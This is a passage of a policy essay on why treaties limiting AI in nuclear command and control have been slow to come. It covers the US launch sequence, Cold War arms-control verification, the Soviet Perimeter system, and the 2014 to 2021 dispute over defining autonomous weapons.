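# Why binding international limits on AI in nuclear command have been slow to come

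## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what a binding limit would be

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in NC3. The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom have each promised instead that humans will keep control over nuclear use. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that under it, humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and no major operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted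 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

Nuclear diplomacy in general is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended their five-yearly review without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own. No government has yet formally committed to renouncing one.

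### From detection to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. Shanahan (2026), a retired US general, acknowledges in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that other nuclear states do not organise their decisions in exactly the same way. He also distinguishes command and control, which is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make this possible. Outsiders tend to confuse the two.

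In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a National Security Council policy of 1948. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the command hardware comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects their upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

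A missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. American land-based missiles sit in silos at known places, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* stresses how vulnerable both they and the command system are. The United States therefore keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The president doesn't have to use this option and may instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate later with the forces that survive, as Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* But keeping the option open determines how quickly the steps described below must happen.

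Infrared satellites detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars pick up the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. These sensors form the early-warning part of NC3 and are already semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret its output. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could extend this automation. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor.

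Officers then have to assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The American system follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The rule protects against faults peculiar to one kind of sensor, but it takes time because the radar cannot confirm anything until the missile comes into view. Computers already collate the data. AI could bring in far more of it, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would connect satellite, radar and other intelligence. Agahi cautions that recognising a threat is harder than recognising a launch, because it depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Dumbacher adds that good training data for a warning model are hard to produce. Nobody has ever recorded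 a nuclear missile attack, so the data cannot come from real examples.

If the warning still looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. They describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the possible replies. Hardened satellites and a flying command post, a modified Boeing 747, are meant to keep these conversations going during a war. The communication links are largely automated, but people give the advice. The conference is the natural place for decision support, software that summarises information, estimates what is happening or proposes options to a human who decides.

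Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to take all this in and choose. A military aide carries the "football", a case with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. The president could ask Strategic Command for an option outside the book if time allowed, but planners have already done much of the choosing in peacetime. AI could therefore affect the choice by helping planners draft the plans, as well as by ranking or adapting options during a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders could receive a machine-generated list of options that lacks the more inventive human solutions. It also raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, which stress makes worse.

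To give the order, the president reads out codes from a card, the "biscuit", that identify him to officers at the Pentagon. Either the secretary of defense or an officer in the command centre can confirm that the order is genuine. The order then goes out, and relay aircraft can pass it to submarines if necessary. Machines already carry and encode these messages. AI could conceivably help route them around damaged links or check that they are authentic. Congress has shown some unease about using AI to check authenticity. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 lists the validation of messages from command authorities among the safeguards that AI "should not compromise".

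Execution is the fastest step. Bruce Blair, an expert on American command systems quoted by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that the war room would take about a minute to act, land-based missiles two minutes to fire and submarines 15. No one can recall the weapons after launch. Electronic locks have guarded against unauthorised use since the 1960s, and onboard computers steer the missiles in flight. The only task left to humans is turning an authentic order into a launch, and AI could enter this step only by taking over that task.

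NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers, allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves between 18 and 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Every minute that officers spend confirming an attack therefore leaves the president one minute less to decide. Faster assessment could give the president longer to think, which is a large part of AI's appeal in these systems. But it could also mean that a mistaken assessment reaches the president before anyone has had time to question it.

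### Launching, advising and detecting

A binding limit could apply to three different uses of AI in this sequence, which are launching weapons, advising decision-makers and detecting attacks. Proposals often cover all three with the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a step cannot happen until a human acts, but the phrase is vague unless the step is specified.

A ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons would apply to the order and its execution. No weapon could be launched unless a human decided to use it and humans carried out that decision. This is the easiest limit to put into words. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read plainly, this covers the decision but not the information behind it.

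AI that only advises is harder to limit. Shanahan argues mainly that the gravest risks may come from software that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from machines with direct authority over weapons. A president could keep every formal power and still choose among options that a program had selected, based on a summary that a program had written. French and British policy partly covers such uses by promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the American nuclear review of 2022 used similar language. But a human who only reads and forwards a machine's summary is also involved, and a binding text would have to specify whether that is enough. It would also have to define which programs count, because much of what reaches a president in a crisis comes from ordinary intelligence systems outside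 NC3.

Limits on AI used for detection would apply to satellites, radars and the software behind them. A strict rule here might do harm. Technical failures have caused some past false alarms, and software that recognises a faulty sensor could prevent the next one. But Dumbacher considers inaccurate information being fed into intelligence or command systems to be the key AI risk in the nuclear field. The same program could prevent some errors and introduce others. Its value depends on whether it makes fewer dangerous errors than the arrangement it replaces, and outsiders have no way to measure that.

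A binding limit would also have to define what it covers. Missile warning has long relied on automation, in which a machine carries out a step without a human act at that moment, mostly by following fixed rules. A limit on automation would therefore outlaw equipment already in service. A limit on AI in the narrower sense, software trained on data instead of written as rules, would leave that equipment alone but would need a test for distinguishing trained software from rule-based software. Common usage is too broad to provide one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses AI as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that once required human thought. Dumbacher expects most of the current American upgrades to replace analog equipment with digital and to involve little machine learning. The likely exceptions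 are planning, early warning and the integration of intelligence, so a ban confined to launching would not affect any of them.

### What each kind of commitment obliges a state to do

National policy, such as the 2022 review or the statement in the 2025 defence act, is the weakest form of limit internationally. It can be quite effective at home, since officers follow it and budgets reflect it, but the government has no obligation to other states to keep it. A new administration can replace a review, and Congress can amend a statute, without asking or notifying anyone abroad.

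A joint statement is a political declaration in which two or more governments publicly make the same commitment. It creates expectations, and a government that goes back on it may damage its reputation or face retaliation, but doing so breaks no law. A government can easily leave by announcing that it no longer holds the view, or just by not repeating it. The 2024 affirmation by Joe Biden and Xi has this form. The Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, is even looser and concerns "major military actions" in general.

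A UN General Assembly resolution expresses the view of the states that vote for it. Outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, it can only recommend, whatever verb it uses. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight over NC3. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to inform other states of them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". No state breaches international law by ignoring the resolution, even if it voted in favour, so no state would need to withdraw from it. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against it.

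A binding limit usually takes the form of a treaty. States consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying, and US ratification normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A party that breaks the treaty violates international law, and a serious enough breach entitles the other parties to suspend or end it. Arms control treaties commonly let states withdraw. The NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Some treaties also expire, as New START did. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is legally binding on its parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

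Negotiators can postpone the choice between these forms. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The mandate of their expert group for 2024 to 2026 was to work out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which, as Bruun and colleagues explain, left open whether the result would be legally binding.

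Several obstacles have kept governments from turning their existing promises into a treaty on NC3. Governments keep the workings of these systems secret, which makes it very difficult for one party to verify another's compliance. They also disagree about what autonomy and human control mean. Governments that are modernising their missile-warning systems do not want to give up tools they may need. Russia has refused limits that other governments proposed. The United States, Russia and China each doubt that the others would keep a promise if nobody could detect a violation.

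## Why Cold War agreements left command systems alone, 1963 to 2013

Between 1963 and 2013 Washington and Moscow negotiated many nuclear agreements. Most limited missiles, launchers, bombers or warheads, and a few gave the two governments ways to talk in an emergency. None restricted how either side interpreted a warning, reached a decision or sent a launch order. AI hardly figured in nuclear diplomacy then, but the reasons negotiators avoided command systems, chiefly secrecy, also apply to AI.

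### What the treaties counted

One of the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), reached in May 1972, froze the number of launchers each side had for long-range missiles on land and at sea. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction but could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and the agreement did not limit that number. Each government checked the other with its own satellites and listening posts and promised not to interfere with the other's. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare these talks with similar ones in 1964, which failed. They attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 had made it possible to check a freeze without entering the other country.

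The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, came closer to the command system than any other limit of the period. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses it to show that policymakers pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. The treaty restricted defences against missiles. A large early-warning radar can also guide such defences, so the treaty required any new one to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Arms control therefore did reach early warning once, but the rule covered only where the radars stood and which way they faced, and did not restrict the computers behind them.

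Inspections came later, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit plants that held secrets about stealth technology and radar. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans asked for access to a single missile factory and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

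New START, which entered into force in 2011, shows how far this practice had developed by the end of the period. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The counting rules favoured what inspectors could check. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, because bombers are not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons and an inspector would have found nothing to count. The two sides completed more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according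 to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### The hotline, the accident agreement and the data centre

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". It gave leaders another way to find out what was happening before they acted, but it did not restrict the warning systems or what the leaders could order.

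The US–Soviet agreement on accident measures, signed in September 1971, went further. It is legally binding and has no expiry date. Each party agreed to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parties also agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. They had to announce in advance any missile test that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other party.

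This is the closest Cold War practice came to a binding rule about command, and it arguably extends to AI. A government that believed a new program made an unauthorised launch more likely would have a duty to act. But the phrase "as it deems necessary" lets each government judge its own arrangements. The other party has no right to see them and would struggle to prove them inadequate.

The third agreement dealt with warning data. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket, a Black Brant, and the resulting alarm became one of the best-known incidents in Russian early warning. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. American and Russian officers worked side by side in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused their computers to fail. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed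 a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

The joint center never opened. Officials argued over taxes and over who would be liable for damage during construction, and then relations deteriorated. The plan still shows how little the two governments were willing to reveal about their warning systems, even when they were willing to put their officers in the same room. They would have exchanged processed results, such as the time and place of a launch and the general type of missile, but not the raw sensor data or the software that turned the data into a warning.

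### Perimeter and the people in it

The Soviet Union meanwhile built Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, the system people usually have in mind when they talk about a machine starting a nuclear war. In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear a "decapitating" strike, one that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew during the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe, when NATO was preparing to deploy the Pershing II. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) called a troubled and "partially automatic" system. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

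Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives the most careful account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), where he describes Perimeter as part of a longer procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders would first confer and could then issue a "preliminary command", which connected the circuits but launched nothing. The General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil to confirm the attack. The leaders could give the order to fire only after that, and they could also decide against it.

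Perimeter could send that order if the usual channels had failed. It used missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they would broadcast the launch command to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The preliminary command would also authorise at least one reserve command post to issue the order itself if the post confirmed that nuclear explosions had taken place and that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff were gone.

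Accounts differ on what happened next inside the reserve post. In the popular version, a computer checks the conditions and fires. Podvig reports that Soviet officials did discuss an automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" and disclosed to the adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. But the documents he cites show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though how much freedom that person had is unknown. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the work of the journalist Thompson, describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. This account agrees with Podvig that a human was present, but it is more definite about his role than Podvig's evidence allows.

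Perimeter worked by fixed rules, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it used AI. The Soviet Union devised the known safeguards itself. Its engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and its leaders rejected the automatic mode although no treaty required them to.

The reasons no treaty dealt with Perimeter must be partly inferred, but the simplest is that Moscow kept it secret. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States. He doubts that an explanation would have worked, since Washington had shown considerable scepticism about the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. The American analyst Bruce Blair brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993, after the presidents had signed both START treaties. American knowledge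 of Soviet nuclear planning in general was also patchy. A Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officials was ready in 1995, but it did not become public until 2009, when the National Security Archive released it as *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

The two sides also had reason to keep the hardware. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States had rockets of its own that could broadcast launch orders to its forces. A government that trusts its orders to get through after an attack has less need to fire on a warning alone, so banning such backups might have made both sides more nervous. It would have been more sensible to ban only the automatic mode, but satellites could not have verified such a ban, because the rockets and the bunker would have looked the same from outside whether a person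 or a circuit made the final check.

### What an inspection gives away

Inspectors could in principle have gone into the bunker. Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why governments refuse this sort of access. They start from the fact that agreements to stop building weapons are rare, even though both rivals would save money. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

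Their model has two states. One of them, B, might arm in secret, while A tries to find out. In each period B can pay a cost *k* for a weapons programme that succeeds with probability *λ*. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*, which depends on how much access A has. Cheating does not pay for B as long as

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W-V)$$

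*S* is the value the two sides save by having a deal. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The discount factor *δ* is less than one, so future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is what B stands to lose. B forfeits its reward for compliance if the programme succeeds, since the weapons then become known, or if A detects the programme first. The right side is B's gain from cheating, minus the cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a minimum level of access that will deter B from cheating.

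There is also a maximum amount of access that B can safely allow. Inspectors learn more than whether B is complying, and some of what they learn would help A in a war or an arms race. With enough access, A would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. B can foresee this and will refuse. A deal that relies on inspection is therefore possible only if the least access that would expose cheating is no greater than the most that B can safely allow. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, B could allow full access, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In this account, distrust prevents arms control only when the access needed to overcome it is itself dangerous.

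Iraq in the 1990s is the closest of Coe and Vaynman's cases to nuclear command. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors who searched these places thoroughly would have learned how to reach him. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he had something to hide. Inspecting a nuclear command system would raise the same problem more acutely, because such a system exists to keep leaders alive and in contact with their forces.

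The evidence for the theory is good but uneven. For the Cold War it comes mainly from American records, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain. Secrecy also explains only why one kind of deal is hard to design, not why governments try for a deal in one decade and lose interest in the next. Other factors help determine whether rivals reach agreement. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty from domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

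*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies suffer most from this problem. It classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Wide use matters because inspecting a widely used technology reveals a great deal beyond what the agreement covers. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, which made them good subjects for treaties. Almost no agreements have emerged on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

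Vaynman and Volpe's main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers discussed limiting in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s without success. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to destroy it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that this made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could disclose information about American space systems at "an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to present the same problem. The differences between a military program and a civilian one would lie deep in the code, and governments will not want rivals to read code that resembles what they use elsewhere.

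Their categories need some adjustment for NC3. A nuclear command bunker is easy to tell from a civilian office, but a treaty on NC3 would have to separate permitted military software from forbidden military software, which is no easier than separating military from civilian uses. Command networks are also less isolated than nuclear fuel plants, which international inspectors visit routinely without learning much about a country's other forces. American warning satellites, for example, also support missile defence and conventional operations, so an inspector who traced their data would soon see much more than the nuclear forces.

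### Counting warheads and reading software

Suppose that inspectors arrive at a missile base under New START. They choose a missile that the host has declared to carry three warheads, and they already know where its silo is. The host's crew exposes the front section, and the inspectors count the objects on it, which are covered to hide their shapes. If the host says that an object is not a warhead, the inspectors can check with a radiation detector. They leave knowing whether the missile carries three warheads, but not the warheads' design, their targets or the codes that would release them.

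The warhead count also keeps some of its value after the inspectors leave. To add a warhead, a crew has to bring it from storage under guard, open the missile and install it with heavy equipment. Inspectors may return later in the year and choose the same missile. The host might get away with cheating on one missile, but it would have to cheat on many to change the military balance, and each one would raise the chance of discovery.

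Suppose a treaty allowed trained software to sort sensor data but forbade it to declare an attack unless an officer had confirmed the finding. Inspectors visiting a warning centre could start by watching the officers at work, which would be fairly safe for the host. They would see a person press a button before an alert went out, but they could not tell whether the button did anything or whether the alert also travelled by another route.

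The host might then demonstrate the software with invented data. This would prove that the software can wait for an officer, but not that the version in daily use does or that the settings stay the same in a crisis.

To get further, the inspectors would need the program itself, the values it had learned in training, and a map of the network showing which computers receive its output. An attacker with the program could learn how faint a signal goes undetected and which patterns would be classified as a missile, then try to slip below the threshold or stage a false attack. The map would show which links carry the warning and how many an attacker would have to cut. After working on Perimeter, Yarynich used computer models to show that command systems were the most important and most vulnerable part of nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes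 some of what such a map would cover in Russia. The rocket forces' central command post is in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, and special equipment keeps it in constant contact with combat posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

Even this much access would not prove compliance. The inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read was the code in use, and that no second copy ran somewhere else. Trained software would be harder to check than Perimeter's fixed rules, because nobody can reliably predict everything such a program will do by reading the numbers inside it. After the inspectors left, the host could install a different version in minutes, without any cranes or convoys for a satellite to photograph.

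In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating with software takes few resources and is likely to succeed at once, so *k* is low and *λ* is high. Where the forbidden software would bring a real military advantage, both raise the minimum level of access needed to prove compliance. The network map's value to an attacker lowers the maximum level the host would tolerate. For the treaty in this example, it is hard to see any level of access that would meet both requirements. A visit might still expose a clumsy violation or let officers from the two countries discuss their procedures, but it would not give a government the confidence that it got from counting warheads.

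### Why states wait

Governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on limits before a technology reaches their command systems, when there is less to hide and nothing to remove, but they seldom do. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, also attributes the delay to secrecy, but describes a different mechanism. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. Its rivals hide their work too, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up, and it has little reason to accept limits while its lead looks safe. By the time it discovers how close they are, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

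Early limits appeal to a leading state only if it has reason to think its advantage will be short. Canfil, who revised the paper in 2026, supports this with data on agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. Early control can happen, since treaties of the 1970s restricted the hostile use of weather modification and the placing of nuclear weapons on the seabed. His 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* also addresses why states wait, and Perry World House cites it for the point that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new.

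The argument fits AI in nuclear command well. A government with better warning software would not advertise it, and its rivals would have to guess how good it was. Each government might prefer to see what the technology can do before giving any of it up. But the longer they wait, the more a limit would require them to remove software that officers already rely on.

Perry World House itself thinks that people often overstate such obstacles. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which armed forces can absorb the results, which is slow enough to leave years for an agreement to take effect. It adds that much of the technology comes from private companies, whose standards and testing practices are partly public and would be easier to write into an agreement than those of a classified programme. This is a fair answer to the claim that diplomacy can never keep up,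 but it helps less with inspection. Two governments could adopt the same published test for warning software, and each would still have to take the other's word that it was using the software that had passed.

### Limits that need little inspection

Some arms limits can be monitored without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restricted battleships without providing for inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the yards. The radar rule in the ABM Treaty worked in a similar way. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a limit also needs less monitoring when a violation would bring the cheater little. In their example, if a state with advanced nuclear technology promised to keep no more than a hundred warheads, it would need less monitoring than if it promised to have none, because a few hidden warheads would matter much less.

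This reply is somewhat persuasive for a ban on machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves. If commanders see no advantage in such a machine, they have little reason to build one in secret, and the other side can accept weak evidence that they haven't. Secrecy would also defeat one purpose of the machine, because it cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists. That was presumably why the Soviet officials who considered an automatic mode wanted to announce it. But the Soviet Union built the rest of Perimeter in secret. A government that fears a strike on its leadership may want such a machine to ensure retaliation, whether or not it deters an attack. That fear would be greatest in a crisis, when the other side would be least willing to rely on weak evidence.

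The reply is much weaker for software that detects attacks or advises leaders. Better warning is a real advantage, so the temptation to cheat is stronger, and the evidence of cheating is in the code and the network. A treaty could still regulate something visible from outside, such as a radar's location, but it could not deal in the same way with what the software behind the radar recommends.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments should try to limit behaviour instead of equipment. Each side would then watch what the other does without having to inspect what it owns. They concede that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. For software in a nuclear command system, that damage could be a launch, which nobody would accept as the first sign of a breach. The approach suits smaller duties better, such as the duty in the 1971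 agreement to report unidentified objects on a warning screen. Even there, a government can tell whether a message arrived, but not whether the other side saw something and kept quiet.

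## The dispute over what counts as autonomy, 2014 to 2021

Governments first argued at length about machine control of force in talks on battlefield weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, reported on robots that could kill without a human decision. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, pressed governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, 2019) describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty. Its parties, 125 at the end of 2018, can add protocols on particular weapons. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference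 Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, a ban on autonomous weapons would have taken the same form. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

The talks opened in 2014 with 87 states, and attendance stayed between 84 and 94 up to April 2018, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). From 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), open to every party, led the work.

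Nuclear weapons were peripheral to these talks. The convention's title confines it to conventional weapons, and Russia insisted in 2018 that work on a definition should not go beyond the convention's scope. The discussion also centred on whether weapons that find and attack their own targets could comply with the laws of war, whereas much of the danger in NC3 comes from sensors, software and advice, which are not weapons. None of the main definitions mentioned nuclear weapons. Even so, nuclear-armed governments had to put in writing what they meant by autonomy and human control, and their disagreements also apply to NC3.

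### What each side wanted to cover

The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive that defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches is therefore autonomous, and navies have had such guns since about 1980. A homing missile fired at a target that a pilot has chosen is only "semi-autonomous". The directive does not apply to mines, cyber operations or unarmed craft.

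The American definition of autonomy depends on who selects the targets, not on how sophisticated the software is. The US delegation compared that sophistication to the fuel in a rocket engine, which can be solid or liquid without changing how the law of war applies. The Pentagon lists "timing of when to fire" among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself, so a machine that decided when to launch nuclear missiles at targets chosen by human planners years earlier could arguably qualify as semi-autonomous. The directive would not permit such a machine, because separate US policy reserves nuclear use to the president. But a treaty that borrowed the directive's definition of autonomy might not cover it, even though it is the machine that people fear most.

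China offered the narrowest definition. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, analysed its position paper of April 2018, which listed five characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
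- it learns from its surroundings and develops beyond human expectations.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) later proposed a ban on weapons with all five features in its definition. As Kania pointed out, a weapon with an off switch therefore falls outside the definition. So does a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians. The ban would probably cover only weapons that no army would want. In 2011, the Chinese military's own dictionary had defined autonomous weapons much more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

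Days after submitting the position paper, the Chinese delegation called for a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, Wareham recorded. Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on democracies while keeping its own options open. China gave a different reason, which would also explain the narrow proposal. It said the technology has civilian uses too, so a wider discussion would cause more disagreement and be less likely to reach a result.

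Russia excluded almost as much, but in a different way. Its defence ministry's working definition, in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (Russian Federation, 2018), covers unmanned equipment that "is not a munition" and that works by remote control, autonomously or both. That wording would include ordinary military drones, but in the same paper Russia refused to discuss drones as LAWS and held that no existing weapon belonged in the category, however automated, which left only future machines with "advanced" AI. Russia objected to any definition based on identifying targets and ordering the attack because it would cover weapons already in service. It added that machines perform these functions better than people in some conditions.

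The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, defined autonomy by the human's role rather than the machine's abilities. It wanted to ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) uses nearly the same wording. This definition can cover old weapons as well as future ones, but it excludes a remotely piloted drone whose crew chooses each target. By April 2018 the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban. One was China, so even these states did not agree on what to ban.

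The table applies the four definitions to particular systems. The entries follow from the wording and are not official rulings.

| System | United States | China | Russia | Ban campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous | Outside | Outside, because it already exists | Depends on the sailor's control |
| Homing missile fired at a target a pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside | Outside |
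| Future armed robot that picks its own targets but has an off switch | Autonomous | Outside | Inside | Inside, unless supervision is meaningful |
| Early-warning satellite or radar | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Machine that launches nuclear missiles at preset targets | Arguably semi-autonomous | Outside if anyone can stop it | Unclear, since missiles are munitions | Inside |

*Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, attributes such differences to states' technology, strategic interests and moral views. The American and Russian positions fit this explanation well, since each government defined autonomy so that weapons it already relied on stayed legal.

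### Where the words are ambiguous

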